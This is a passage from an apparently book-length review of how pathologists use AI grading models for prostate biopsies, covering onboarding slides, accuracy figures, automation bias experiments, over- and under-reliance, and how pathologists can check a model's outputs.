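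One interviewee compared a model to a telephone, which people rely on without knowing how it works. But a caller notices at once when the line goes dead, while a wrong grade can look as plausible as a right one, and a model can repeat it consistently. Another interviewee made a better comparison, to the machines in a clinical chemistry laboratory. The chemist is responsible for the machines' results and cannot blame a badly calibrated machine. By the same reasoning, a pathologist should be able to refuse to use a model whose output she doubts.

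Responsibility also gives pathologists a reason to learn about a model's design. One of the Dutch interviewees argued that pathologists need to know how a model was built so that they can trace the source of an error. Others thought that the need for an explanation should grow with the harm a mistake could do. They would want to know more about a model that diagnosed a complex disease than about one that counted dividing cells.

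One of the British pathologists said that relying on a model to screen a case would be like signing a trainee's report without reviewing it. Paige also compares its software to a resident or fellow. A pathologist asks a specialist for a second opinion because she may want to defer to him, but she reviews a trainee's work because she is responsible for it. Someone who thinks of a model as a specialist may therefore check it less than someone who thinks of it as a trainee, even if both have read the same fact sheet.

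A borderline grade is also hard to check, because the pathologist has to make the same judgement on which specialists disagree, and she may already have seen the model's answer. This weakens the argument in Drogt (2024), *The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine*, that cancer grading is a low-risk use of AI because pathologists can check the result manually. One pathologist in that study warned that AI works less well outside research settings.

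Pathologists may also have to defend a grade to the doctors who act on it. Procter and colleagues watched pathologists present their findings to the treating doctors, radiologists and nurses at breast cancer meetings, and saw that unusual results could start a debate. A pathologist who had changed her grade because of a model would need a better reason than the model's output. But one of the pathologists in the British interviews said of the clinicians, "they don't question us". Perhaps clinicians mainly ask questions about unusual cases, where a model's advice is also most likely to need defending.

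Interviews can miss parts of daily work that people take for granted. When Milota and colleagues began observing the Dutch department, they learned that the staff had used AI-supported dictation for years, which nobody had mentioned in the earlier interviews. In *Some observations on the experience of AI decision support systems*, Procter, Rouncefield and Tolmie report on two years of research with pathologists who tried out software that points to suspicious areas in prostate biopsies. They consider trust between colleagues, in the organisation and in the technology crucial to whether laboratories adopt such tools.

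Pathologists can still have questions about a model's output after they have used it. In the hospital study by Browning and colleagues, eight of the 11 pathologists completed a final survey after each had reported at least 50 prostate biopsies with AI. All eight felt confident using the model, but only five found its Gleason output easy to interpret, and two did not. Inexperience in pathology is unlikely to be the main reason, since five of the six who answered a survey at the start had worked in the field for more than 16 years.

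## What did training for one grading model teach, and did it change decisions?

A team at Google trained 20 pathologists to use its grading model before testing how well they graded with it. The lesson the pathologists valued most was a rule about when to take the model's grade seriously. Those who mentioned the rule afterwards had gained more from the model than those who did not, though the training may not have been the reason. The rule did not cover when to overrule the model.

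### The slides and the weekly summary

The 20 were the general pathologists in the crossover trial by Nagpal and colleagues. Each graded 240 biopsies twice, once with the model and once without it. Cai and colleagues wrote the training material, or onboarding, around the requests pathologists had made in the team's *Hello AI* interviews. It was a slide deck that each pathologist went through before starting. The grading took eight weeks, at an average of about 60 readings a week, and every week the pathologists received a short summary of the slides as a refresher.

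Part of the deck explained the slide viewer, including its keyboard shortcuts. The rest described the model's training data, the qualifications of the pathologists who had labelled it, and what information the model did and did not receive. It also listed the kinds of case in which the model agreed closely with specialists and the kinds it might get wrong, and compared these with the strengths and weaknesses of general pathologists. It then suggested how to use the model based on that comparison.

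All 20 pathologists received this training, so the trial's gain of 5.6 percentage points came from the model and the slides together. Nobody knows how large the gain would have been with the model alone. The slides may also have affected the grades that pathologists assigned without the model, since someone who has just read that general pathologists tend to grade too high can correct for it on her own.

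### How writing the slides changed the model

Some of the slides were hard to write because the team lacked the information. For example, the images were labelled only with Gleason grades, so the team could not describe how the model performed on crushed tissue. Relabelling them would have taken experts a lot of time, and the team put it off at first. Then the model stopped improving, and the developers suspected they could make progress by working on particular kinds of error. They had the data relabelled with finer categories, including different forms of pattern 5 and tissue with artefacts (damage or marks left by slide preparation).

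The new labels improved the model and let the team tell users where it was weak. The training material was only part of the reason for them. Pathologists' questions had exposed the gap, but the team filled it mainly to make the model more accurate.

Each engineer knew a few of the model's odd errors from working on one part of the system, but nobody kept a list, so Cai and colleagues had to go from person to person to collect them. They also added an introduction to how the model worked, in which they warned that its predictions would look blocky and that its training had included no biology. They found that this explanation needed one or two concrete examples of bewildering mistakes.

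Pathologists' reactions also changed what the developers wanted the model to do. Some pathologists asked for fewer missed tumours and were also particularly alarmed when a model wrongly reported pattern 5, because of what that grade means for a patient's treatment. Others asked the team to concentrate on tissue they themselves found difficult, such as artefacts and precancerous changes. The team collected more examples of these and retrained the model. Cai and colleagues give no before-and-after figures, so it is unclear how much the model improved.

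They recommend drafting the training material before the model is finished and watching a pathologist react to it. Their own team learned what users needed only after building much of the system, and had to redo some of the labelling and testing. Developers also need to recheck the teaching slides whenever they change a model. A model adjusted to miss fewer tumours will usually mark more benign tissue, so an old slide about false alarms could mislead users.

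### Why accuracy figures did not help

The team had many accuracy figures for the model, including precision and recall. For Grade Group 1, precision is the share of the model's Grade Group 1 calls that are correct, and recall is the share of true Grade Group 1 biopsies that the model grades correctly. Pathologists did not know how to use these figures because they had no comparable ones for their own grading.

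The developers could supply such figures for general pathologists as a group. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Gleason Grading* (Nagpal, Foote and colleagues, 2020) compared a Google model with 19 general pathologists on 498 biopsies that contained tumour. The model's grade matched the specialists' majority opinion in 71.7% of cases, and the general pathologists' grades matched it in 58.0%. On the simpler question of whether a biopsy contained any tumour, the two were almost equal, at 94.3% for the model and 94.7% for the pathologists. A general pathologist could therefore expect more help with grading cancer than with finding it. But if she had only these averages, her best policy would be to copy the model's grade every time, including its errors.

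When Cai's team broke the comparison down by grade, one of the model's clearest advantages was in telling Grade Group 1 from Grade Group 2. Pathologists could not yet use the result in this form, because recall measures how often the model is right among cases that specialists gave a particular grade. A pathologist reading a new case does not have the specialists' grade. She has her own first impression and the model's grade, so she needs accuracy figures based on those.

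Some invented numbers show the difference. A pathologist hesitates between Grade Groups 1 and 2 on 100 biopsies. Specialists would put 60 in Grade Group 1 and 40 in Grade Group 2, and the model agrees with them on 80% of the biopsies in each group.

| | Specialists say 1 | Specialists say 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says 1 | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Model says 2 | 12 | 32 | 44 |

A pathologist should give more weight to the model's grade 1 results than to its grade 2 results. The rows of the table show that the model is right in 48 of the 56 cases it grades as 1 (86%), but in only 32 of the 44 it grades as 2 (73%). Recall doesn't show this difference, because it is 80% for both grades.

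These percentages depend on how common each grade is among the patients. If only 30 of the 100 biopsies were Grade Group 1 and the model's recall stayed the same, the model would be right 63% of the time when it assigned Grade Group 1 and 90% of the time when it assigned Grade Group 2. Advice that suits one laboratory could therefore be backwards in another.

Health professionals outside pathology have also had trouble with bare accuracy scores. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, showed 12 health professionals and four students a tutorial on a system that assesses how well stroke patients move. When the researchers asked how accurate the system would have to be, most participants struggled to answer. Several named figures between 80% and 90%, though one of them didn't know whether that was possible. Participants wanted to see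 how the system compared with human therapists and how it did on difficult and borderline cases, and to try it out.

Even after hearing an explanation of how the system worked, only three of the 16 participants correctly guessed all three of its outputs for a new case.

### A rule for Grade Groups 1 and 2

Cai and colleagues used their comparison to give pathologists advice in the training slides. When a pathologist was unsure between Grade Groups 1 and 2 and the model had chosen 1, the advice was that "this might be a scenario to carefully consider the AI's suggestion", because she could otherwise put a Grade Group 1 cancer in Grade Group 2.

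A core might have mostly well-formed, separate glands and a few that look poorly formed. Those few could be pattern 4, or pattern 3 glands cut at an angle. Telling the two apart was the most common dispute among the specialists in the study by Egevad and colleagues. The pathologist leans towards 3+4, but the model marks all the cancer as pattern 3 and proposes 3+3. Following the rule, she re-examines the doubtful glands and perhaps asks for a deeper cut. If she finds no convincing pattern 4, she reports 3+3=6, and the patient is more likely to be offered surveillance. She can still decide on 3+4 after reconsidering.

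Now suppose the model proposes 3+4 for the same core. The rule has nothing to say.

| Pathologist's first impression | Model's grade | What the rule advises |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure between 1 and 2 | 1 | Consider the model's grade carefully |
| Unsure between 1 and 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Sure of 1 | 2 | Nothing |
| Sure of 2 | 1 | Nothing |

A pathologist could take this omission to mean that the model's 2 deserves no special weight, and rely on her own judgement. But she was already leaning towards 3+4, so she might also take the model's grade as confirmation and stop looking. In the invented example, 12 of the 44 biopsies that the model put in Grade Group 2 were really Grade Group 1. A pathologist who accepted the model's grade would overgrade all 12, which is the error the rule was meant to prevent.

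The rule can also do harm in the one situation it covers. Eight of the 56 biopsies that the model called 1 were really Grade Group 2. In those cases, the rule would give a pathologist who had rightly leaned towards 2 a reason to change her mind. The rule guards only against under-reliance. To guard against over-reliance, she would need a second rule, perhaps one that named a kind of gland the model often mistook for pattern 3.

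### What the pathologists remembered

After the trial, 17 of the 20 pathologists completed a survey about how they had used the training material, what they remembered best and how they might have decided without it. Many said the rule was the most valuable part. By their own account, the training changed some of their decisions. One reconsidered a diagnosis when the model proposed 3+3. Another, torn between 3+3 and 3+4, went back to the background information and said it influenced the final grade. One pathologist's main lesson was to "try not to overdiagnose 3+4", which she could have applied without a model.

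Only nine of the 17 brought up the rule, even though all had received the weekly summaries. One had found the slides hard to absorb before seeing the tools in use, and another admitted they should have reread them after a couple of weeks. Cai and colleagues suggest building reminders into pathologists' everyday work, so that they see the information when they need it.

They then compared the accuracy of the nine who had mentioned the rule with that of the eight who had not.

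| | Without the model | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the rule (9) | 71% | 78% | 7 points |
| Did not mention it (8) | 69% | 72% | 3 points |

Over 240 biopsies, a gain of seven percentage points is about 17 more correct grades, and three points is about seven. The two groups performed similarly without the model (p = 0.48), so those who remembered the rule do not seem to have already been much better graders. With the model, the difference between the groups was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.003).

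This is encouraging, but it does not show that the rule caused the larger gain, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. All 17 had seen the same slides, so the comparison is between those who remembered the rule and those who did not, after the same training. A conscientious pathologist may reread the summary every week and also study the model's output more closely. She would then remember the rule and gain more from the model, even if the rule made no difference. The gain could also have helped people remember the rule, since a pathologist who had avoided several mistakes at this border by using the model had good reason to remember advice about it. Or perhaps those who remembered the rule followed the model more often. If the model was more accurate than they were, that alone would have raised their scores, as it did for Anna, who copied the model every time.

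The comparison was also post hoc, meaning the researchers chose it after the study ended. They could have divided the 17 in other ways, such as by who remembered the model's odd errors or who had reread the slides. The more ways there are to divide a small group, the more likely one of them will show a difference by chance. The survey also didn't test memory, so some of the eight may have known and used the rule without mentioning it.

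Cai and colleagues report that the seven-point gain was statistically significant, but they do not report the most important test, which is whether it was larger than the three-point gain. With groups of nine and eight, one or two unusual pathologists could account for much of the difference between the gains.

The trial's data could provide a better test. The rule applies only to biopsies that the model puts in Grade Group 1. If the rule caused the larger gain, most of the extra correct grades should be among those biopsies, with few among the high-grade cancers. The same analysis would show whether pathologists who remembered the rule had mistakenly lowered more Grade Group 2 cancers to Grade Group 1. Cai and colleagues report only overall accuracy. A new trial could settle the question more firmly by including the rule in the training for only half of the pathologists, chosen at random.

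### More trust, but little about overruling

Several pathologists said the training had raised their trust in the model. One would have trusted its grades less without the background information. Another felt more confident because of how the model compared with specialists in urological pathology. A third thought disagreements with the model would have been "more difficult and worrisome" without the training.

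Trusting the model more probably helped these pathologists on average if it graded better than they did, as in the earlier comparison. But someone who trusts a model more in general will also accept more of its wrong grades. The rule was better in this respect than a general assurance because it tied trust to a particular situation.

The slides covered the model's weaknesses, and a few pathologists found this useful. One was glad to know that artefacts would "sometimes be highlighted erroneously". Errors like this are fairly easy to reject, because a pathologist can see that the marked area is not cancer. According to the slides, obvious errors might also make more sense to users who remembered that the model had learned from visual patterns. Remembering this could keep a pathologist from giving up on a good model after one absurd outline, but it would not help her spot a wrong 3+3, which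 looks as plausible on the screen as a correct one.

Some later work also treats trust as a goal of training. *A quantitative study of pathologists' perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system*, a survey of 224 pathologists, recommends training clinicians to increase their trust in and understanding of AI. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study in cardiology, health professionals said that trust grows with consistent performance, targeted onboarding and experience of real cases. A training course could increase clinicians' trust and understanding in these ways without teaching them to recognise a wrong answer.

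The 2026 review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 11 of 57 studies reported trust that matched what the AI could do. In three of those 11, clinicians still sometimes relied on the AI too much or showed a related bias, particularly when they were short of time or found its explanations very reassuring. In pathology, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that a model's help could lead to serious diagnostic errors and considers young pathologists the most vulnerable, so it calls for teaching the limits of AI early.

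## How often does wrong advice from a model change a pathologist's mind?

In the most detailed experiment, pathology professionals abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice from a model in about 7% of all the assessments they made with its help. Those assessments include many where the model was right or the participant had been wrong from the start. Another study counted only cases where the participant had been right and the model wrong, and found a rate of about 27%. Participants in that study also stuck to their own mistakes about 22% of the time when the model was right. Neither study tested Gleason grading, so their figures are only a rough guide to what happens with prostate biopsies.

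### An experiment on counting tumour cells

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of breast and bowel cancers. Twenty-five were pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. The participants were not asked to grade the cancers.

Before laboratories test a tumour's DNA, they need to know what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells, because too few can cause a false negative. Counting the cells would take too long, so pathologists estimate the percentage by eye, and they often disagree.

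Each participant estimated 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, estimated the same 20 with a real model's answer on the screen. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. Participants could also display coloured dots on the cells it had detected. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown and blurred after three-quarters of that time. Participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended.

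On average, the model helped. The typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

To count changes of mind, Rosbach and colleagues classed each estimate as right or wrong. An estimate was right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference value. They chose 25% because it is the share of tumour cells that one method of DNA sequencing requires.

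The participants made 560 assessments with the model's help, and in 67 of these they switched to agree with the model. Twenty-nine switches corrected a participant's mistake, while the other 38 replaced a correct assessment with the model's wrong one. Switching from right to wrong in this way is called a negative consultation. The researchers used it to measure automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, and reported a rate of 7% (38 of 560).

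### Seven percent of what?

Wrong advice can overturn a correct judgement only if the participant was initially right and the model was wrong. Many of the 560 assessments do not meet this condition. The Pathologist, a trade magazine, nevertheless described the result as 7 out of every 100 cases in which the pathologist was initially right.

Rosbach and colleagues do not report how many of the 560 met the condition. If 200 did, wrong advice changed the participant's mind in 19% of them, and if 100 did, in 38%. A hospital can use the 7% to estimate how many errors to expect overall, as long as its own model is wrong about as often as this one. But a pathologist needs the higher figure to judge how well people resist wrong advice.

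The 7% is also hard to compare with results from other fields. Rosbach and colleagues note that it falls within the 6% to 11% range found in an earlier review of other medical specialties. But a model that is wrong more often gives doctors more chances to follow wrong advice, so two groups could have the same rate even if one was much easier to mislead.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, calculated rates for only the relevant cases. Their 32 participants, who ranged from medical students to specialists, looked for dividing cells in images of brain tumours. They worked alone first, then with a model at least three months later. The researchers could compare model use for 25 of the participants, and the results below are averages for those 25.

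| Judgement alone | Model | Followed the better judgement | Ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 73.5% | 26.5% (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Right | 77.9% | 22.1% (under-reliance) |

The participants gave up more than a quarter of their correct judgements when the model was wrong, despite an on-screen warning to rely on themselves. Some of their improvement may have come from practice, because each of them received a report of their mistakes after the first round.

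### Would they have changed their minds anyway?

Rosbach (2024), the first report on the tumour-cell experiment, argues that counting negative consultations separates automation bias from other biases. But the count does not separate automation bias from ordinary inconsistency.

Suppose 28% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. A participant first estimates 30%, which is on the correct side of the cutoff. Two weeks later she ignores the model and estimates 22%, which is on the wrong side. If the model's estimate was 18%, her change counts as a negative consultation even though the model didn't influence it. Typical errors are 12 to 15 points, so such crossings are probably common on images close to the cutoff.

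Like the Istanbul study, the experiment had no comparison group that worked twice without a model. If such a group had switched to the wrong answer 20 times in 560 on the images the model got wrong, only about 18 of the 38 harmful switches would be due to the model. Some of the 29 helpful switches may also have happened by chance. The rates reported by Gu and colleagues have the same weakness, since everyone in their study also worked alone first and with the model second.

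An older experiment by Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, handled this problem better. The researchers asked 11 pathologists to tell two types of liver cancer apart on 80 slides. This matters because a liver transplant is an accepted treatment for one type but often ruled out for the other. Like Nagpal and colleagues, the researchers used a crossover design, with at least two weeks between the two readings of each slide.

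Kiani and colleagues compared pathologists' accuracy with and without the model, separately for slides the model got right and slides it got wrong. Because the order was balanced, accidental changes of mind should largely cancel out.

Correct advice from the model multiplied a pathologist's odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3, while wrong advice cut them to about a quarter. By these figures, a pathologist who would be right 90% of the time alone (odds of 9 to 1) would be right about 97% of the time with correct advice and about 70% with wrong advice.

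Overall accuracy rose only from 89.8% to 91.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model was right in 84% of readings, so many small gains and a few large losses almost cancelled out.

Wrong advice seemed to reduce accuracy most on difficult tumours. On the least differentiated ones, whose cells look least like normal tissue, the pathologists were right 76% of the time alone, 95% with correct advice and 31% with wrong advice. On easier tumours, the figures were 92%, 98% and 65%. But the 76% covers all the difficult tumours, and the ones the model got wrong may also have been the hardest for people, so the wrong advice probably caused only part of the drop from 76% to 31%.

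This model is at least six years old and was less accurate than the pathologists who used it. A newer model would give wrong advice less often, but pathologists might not find that advice any easier to resist.

### How far do people move towards a model's estimate?

Counting switches at 25% ignores most changes of mind. A participant who lowers her estimate from 70% to 50% after seeing the model's 40% has moved a long way, but she has not crossed the line. Psychologists measure such movement with the weight of advice:

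weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first estimates 40%, the model's estimate is 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, because she moved halfway to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and 1 means she adopted the model's.

The formula works badly when the pathologist's first estimate is close to the model's. If her first estimate is 40%, the model's is 41% and her final estimate is 45%, the weight is 5. If her first estimate and the model's are identical, the formula divides by zero. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a version whose result always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance she moved by the sum of that distance and the distance between her final estimate and the model's.

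| Final estimate (first 40%, model 60%) | Weight of advice | Version between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The average on this version was 0.51. But a participant who moves away from the model still scores above zero, as the first row shows, so someone who ignored the model and whose answers were just inconsistent would appear to rely on it a little.

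Rosbach and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a participant's final estimate from their own first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the model's estimate, with a weight of 0.44. In the example, that gives 0.55 × 40 + 0.44 × 60, or about 48%, before adding the equation's constant. The researchers conclude that participants anchored on the model, giving it almost as much influence as their own judgement.

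A weight of 0.44 is not necessarily too high. When two people make independent estimates of similar quality, the average is usually better than either estimate because some errors cancel out. Rosbach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that moving about halfway towards independent advice is reasonable. People usually move only about 30% of the way. The word "bias" fits best when someone gives a model more weight than its accuracy justifies.

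The weight of advice may also overstate the model's influence, because the model's estimate is related to the truth. Suppose the correct answer is 40%, a participant first estimates 60% and the model estimates 42%. On her second look, she ignores the model, studies the cells more carefully and answers 45%. Her weight of advice is (45 − 60) / (42 − 60) = 0.83, which suggests that she followed the model closely, even though she changed her answer only because she re-examined the cells.

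Researchers could check for this by having people estimate each image twice without seeing the model's estimates, then adding the model's estimates to the same equation. Any weight those estimates received could not be due to their influence, so researchers could subtract it from the 0.44.

The model's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's first one, and 0.30 when it was further away. Participants may often have been able to tell good advice from bad. However, a careful second look would also bring them nearer to the more accurate estimate, so some of the difference would appear even if they had ignored the model. The 0.30 is harder to explain by a second look, because in those cases the participant's own first estimate was closer to the truth. That makes it the strongest sign in the experiment that poor advice moved participants' estimates towards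 the model's.

### Why the average improved despite the harmful switches

Harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29, yet the average error fell. This can happen because the average error measures how far estimates are from the truth, while a switch depends only on which side of 25% the estimate is on. Four invented images illustrate this.

| Correct percentage | First estimate | Final estimate | Error before and after | Switch at 25% |
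|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 85 | 70 | 25 → 10 | None |
| 50 | 30 | 42 | 20 → 8 | None |
| 27 | 30 | 24 | 3 → 3 | Harmful |
| 23 | 20 | 27 | 3 → 4 | Harmful |

The average error falls from 12.75 points to 6.25, even though both switches are harmful. In the real experiment, the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's in 297 assessments and further away in 234. Participants who moved towards the model's estimate therefore tended to improve, usually without crossing the threshold.

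Unlike the two near misses in the table, the real harmful switches had large errors, averaging 23.6 points, about twice the average for all assessments with the model. These switches made up 7% of those assessments but about 13% of the total error.

When a laboratory has to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a DNA test, which side of the cutoff an estimate falls on can matter more than how far it is from the true value. Gleason grading also has cutoffs. In the earlier core, a pathologist judged 45% of the cancer to be pattern 4. If a model's estimate is 57% and she gives both estimates equal weight, she ends at 51%, a change of only six points that moves the patient from Grade Group 2 to Grade Group 3.

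### Time pressure, experience and confidence

Harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 assessments each. The errors in those switches averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but they varied so widely that, with only 19 in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants seemed to rely more on the model when they were hurried. The model's weight in the equation rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The weight of advice, in the version that lies between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

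Greater trust in the model is one explanation. Another is that participants began both rounds with the same images and the same time condition, so their first estimates of the timed images were rushed too. A rushed estimate predicts a person's later answer less well, and this alone could lower the weight of that estimate and raise the model's. A ten-second countdown also differs from normal work pressure, which comes from the number of cases waiting. A pathologist with many cases waiting can still spend longer on a difficult one.

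More experienced participants relied on the model less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band. The total difference between the lowest and highest bands was 0.18, though only two participants were in the lowest. Experienced participants may also have rejected more of the model's useful corrections, so this result does not show that they used it better.

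Participants who felt surer of their first estimate also relied on the model slightly less, but those who felt surer of their final estimate had relied on it more. They rated their confidence after giving each estimate, so their final confidence may have come from seeing that the model agreed with them. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with the model's help.

### When the model repeats the pathologist's mistake

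A count of negative consultations misses cases where the pathologist and the model make the same mistake, because there is no correct judgement to overturn. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for such cases among the same 28 participants and 20 images.

They selected assessments in which the participant's first and final estimates were both more than five points from the truth. In 78 of these, the model's estimate was within 15 points of the participant's first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In another 139, the model's estimate was further from the participant's first estimate.

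| | Model close to the first estimate | Model further away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the participant's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of the model's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to give more credit to information that fits what one already believes. Participants were more confident when the model agreed with them, even though all of these final estimates were wrong.

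The difference in weights is less certain. When two estimates are close together, it is hard to tell which one the participant followed. The weight of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17, so the true weight could well be no higher than the 0.43 in the other column.

It is also sensible for pathologists to feel surer when a model agrees with them, if they and the model usually make different mistakes. The added confidence becomes dangerous when both are prone to errors on the same cases. This is a real possibility in prostate grading, since the model that Tolkach and colleagues tested performed worst on slides where pathologists also disagreed.

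Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but they conclude that it had the opposite effect, because a participant's final distance from the model depended less on the starting distance when there was a countdown (a coefficient of 0.56, compared with 0.65 without one). A simpler explanation is that participants may just have followed the model more when hurried, as the equation in *Stuck on Suggestions* also suggests. Someone who always moves 35% of the way towards the model keeps 65% of the original gap, and someone who moves 44% of the way keeps 56%.

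### Missed cancers with right and wrong advice

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* gives the clearest view of what these errors could mean for patients. Eight pathologists read 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without a model, classifying each as normal tissue, one of two grades of precancerous change, or invasive cancer. Thirty-nine of the biopsies contained invasive cancer, which makes 312 readings for the eight pathologists. They missed the cancer in about 54 of these readings without the model and in 35 with it.

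The model missed six of the 39 cancers. Eight pathologists each read those six slides with its wrong advice. They missed the cancer in 19 of the 48 readings and found it in the other 29.

The model probably did not cause all 19 errors, since the same pathologist had recognised the cancer without the model in only five of them. As with the 7%, the percentage depends heavily on the denominator. Those five are 1.6% of the 312 cancer readings, but at least 15% of the diagnoses that pathologists got right without the model on the slides where it was wrong. They can have been right without it in at most 34 of those 48 readings, namely the five and the 29 in which they also found the cancer with the model.

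The less experienced pathologists made the more serious mistakes. A recently qualified pathologist and one without specialist training accepted the model's diagnosis of normal tissue or mild precancerous change. One specialist who followed the model reported severe precancerous change, which is closer to the correct diagnosis and less likely to leave the patient without treatment. The model had marked all six of its wrong diagnoses as low-confidence, but this did not stop the less experienced readers from following them. The study had only five lost diagnoses, too few to show much about the effect of experience.

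The pathologists also missed cancers by rejecting correct advice. In 15 readings, the model recognised invasive cancer but the pathologist reported severe precancerous change instead. In 12 of the 15, the model had marked its diagnosis as high-confidence. These 15 misses from under-reliance are three times the five correct diagnoses that pathologists lost after wrong advice. The published counts leave one of the 35 missed cancers unexplained.

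However, the pathologists missed only about 6% of the cancers that the model had found (15 of 264 readings), compared with 40% of those it had missed. Even a low miss rate adds up when most of the advice is correct.

Across all the biopsies, the pathologists disagreed with the model in 32% of readings, and they corrected a mistake by the model in only about 30% of those disagreements. Many of the other disagreements were about whether tissue was normal or showed mild precancerous change, a distinction that is subjective and matters less to the patient. The model raised three false alarms of invasive cancer, two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three.

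### The cost of rejecting correct advice

Whether over-reliance or under-reliance causes more errors depends on how often each has a chance to occur. In the earlier example of 100 biopsies, only the pathologist is right in 10 and only the model is right in 20. If she behaved like the average participant in the study by Gu and colleagues, she would give up about 3 of her 10 correct grades and accept about 16 of the model's 20 corrections. Under-reliance would then cause about 4 errors and over-reliance about 3, even though the rate of under-reliance is lower.

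If she became more suspicious of the model, she might end up like Ben in that example, who kept all his correct grades but accepted only half of the corrections. She would then grade 80 biopsies correctly instead of about 83. Warnings about automation bias could have this effect if they make people doubt a model in general. Suspicion would be more useful if the model were less accurate than the pathologist.

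The tumour-cell experiment also offers some evidence of under-reliance. Rosbach and colleagues observed that participants seemed reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them, whether or not it was correct. They do not say how often participants refused a correct answer, so there is no matching rate for under-reliance to compare with the 7%.

In *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022) tested how much people rely on a model when assigning Gleason grades. They asked 116 pathologists and pathology students to grade 12 prostate biopsies in an online survey. Accuracy was 87% without a model's recommendation and 92% with one. Some participants were also told how accurate the model was and how it reached its decisions, but this made no significant difference to how much they relied on its recommendations.

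How much participants relied on the tool was related to how useful they thought AI was in general, but not to what they thought of this tool. A general opinion of AI is a poor basis for deciding when to accept a particular grade. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, points out that the researchers recruited through an open Facebook group and did not verify participants' credentials. The five-point gain is also an average, so it does not show how often a wrong Gleason grade from the model led a participant to change a correct one.

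## How can a pathologist check whether a particular output is right?

A pathologist can catch some of a model's errors by looking closely at what it has marked, because inflamed or damaged tissue is often recognisable. A wrong grade on real cancer is much harder to catch. Researchers have built tools for questioning a model, and pathologists who tried them mostly liked them, but there is little evidence that the tools help people reject wrong outputs. In one study, majority voting among several people did help, but it took a lot of staff time.

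### Errors that show on the slide

The easiest errors to recognise are marks on tissue that is not cancer. *Generalizability of a biopsy-trained artificial intelligence algorithm to TURP and HoLEP specimens* (2026) applied a model trained on needle biopsies to tissue from operations used mostly to relieve an enlarged prostate. The model raised false alarms in tissue that the surgeon's instruments had burnt or a laser had altered, and in crowded benign glands.

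On needle biopsies, false alarms are often more plausible. Tolkach and colleagues found that most of their model's false alarms came from benign conditions that mimic cancer and from dense inflammation. The pathologists who reviewed these areas thought most deserved a closer look and extra stains anyway. *A Deep Learning Model for Prostate Adenocarcinoma Classification* (2022) describes similar mistakes, including one in a patch of inflammation whose cells resembled cancer cells.

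These errors happen because a model learns which visual patterns go with which labels, without learning what the patterns are. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways this fails. The model may be given images unlike those it was trained on, such as images of burnt tissue or of tissue stained by another laboratory. It may also have learned a coincidental association, as with one skin cancer model whose predictions were associated with the ink marks surgeons draw on the skin.

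Learning from patterns alone also led to the split that Cai and colleagues described, in which one gland was marked half cancerous and half benign. A model can also only assign the labels its developers gave it, which is why the one built by Saraf and colleagues puts intraductal carcinoma in pattern 4. A pathologist who knows the list of labels can watch for growths that are not on it.

When a model misses a cancer, it leaves no mark for the pathologist to check. Tolkach and colleagues found nothing obvious in common among the tumours their model missed, except that some were on slides that were poorly cut, poorly stained or mechanically damaged. A poor slide is therefore a good reason to search the unmarked tissue with extra care.

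### Why a wrong grade is harder to catch

Suppose a model labels a poorly formed gland as pattern 4, but most specialists would call it pattern 3. The gland is cancerous, the model's outline follows its edge, and pattern 4 is a reasonable reading. There is no obvious error, so the pathologist has only her own judgement to rely on.

When a model points to a spot, it may also change what the pathologist sees there. In *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* (2021), two reviewers reviewed images a second time, now knowing that Paige Prostate had classified them as suspicious and able to see which spot it had flagged. In about half of the images, at least one reviewer changed the diagnosis from benign to glandular atypia (some glands looked abnormal).

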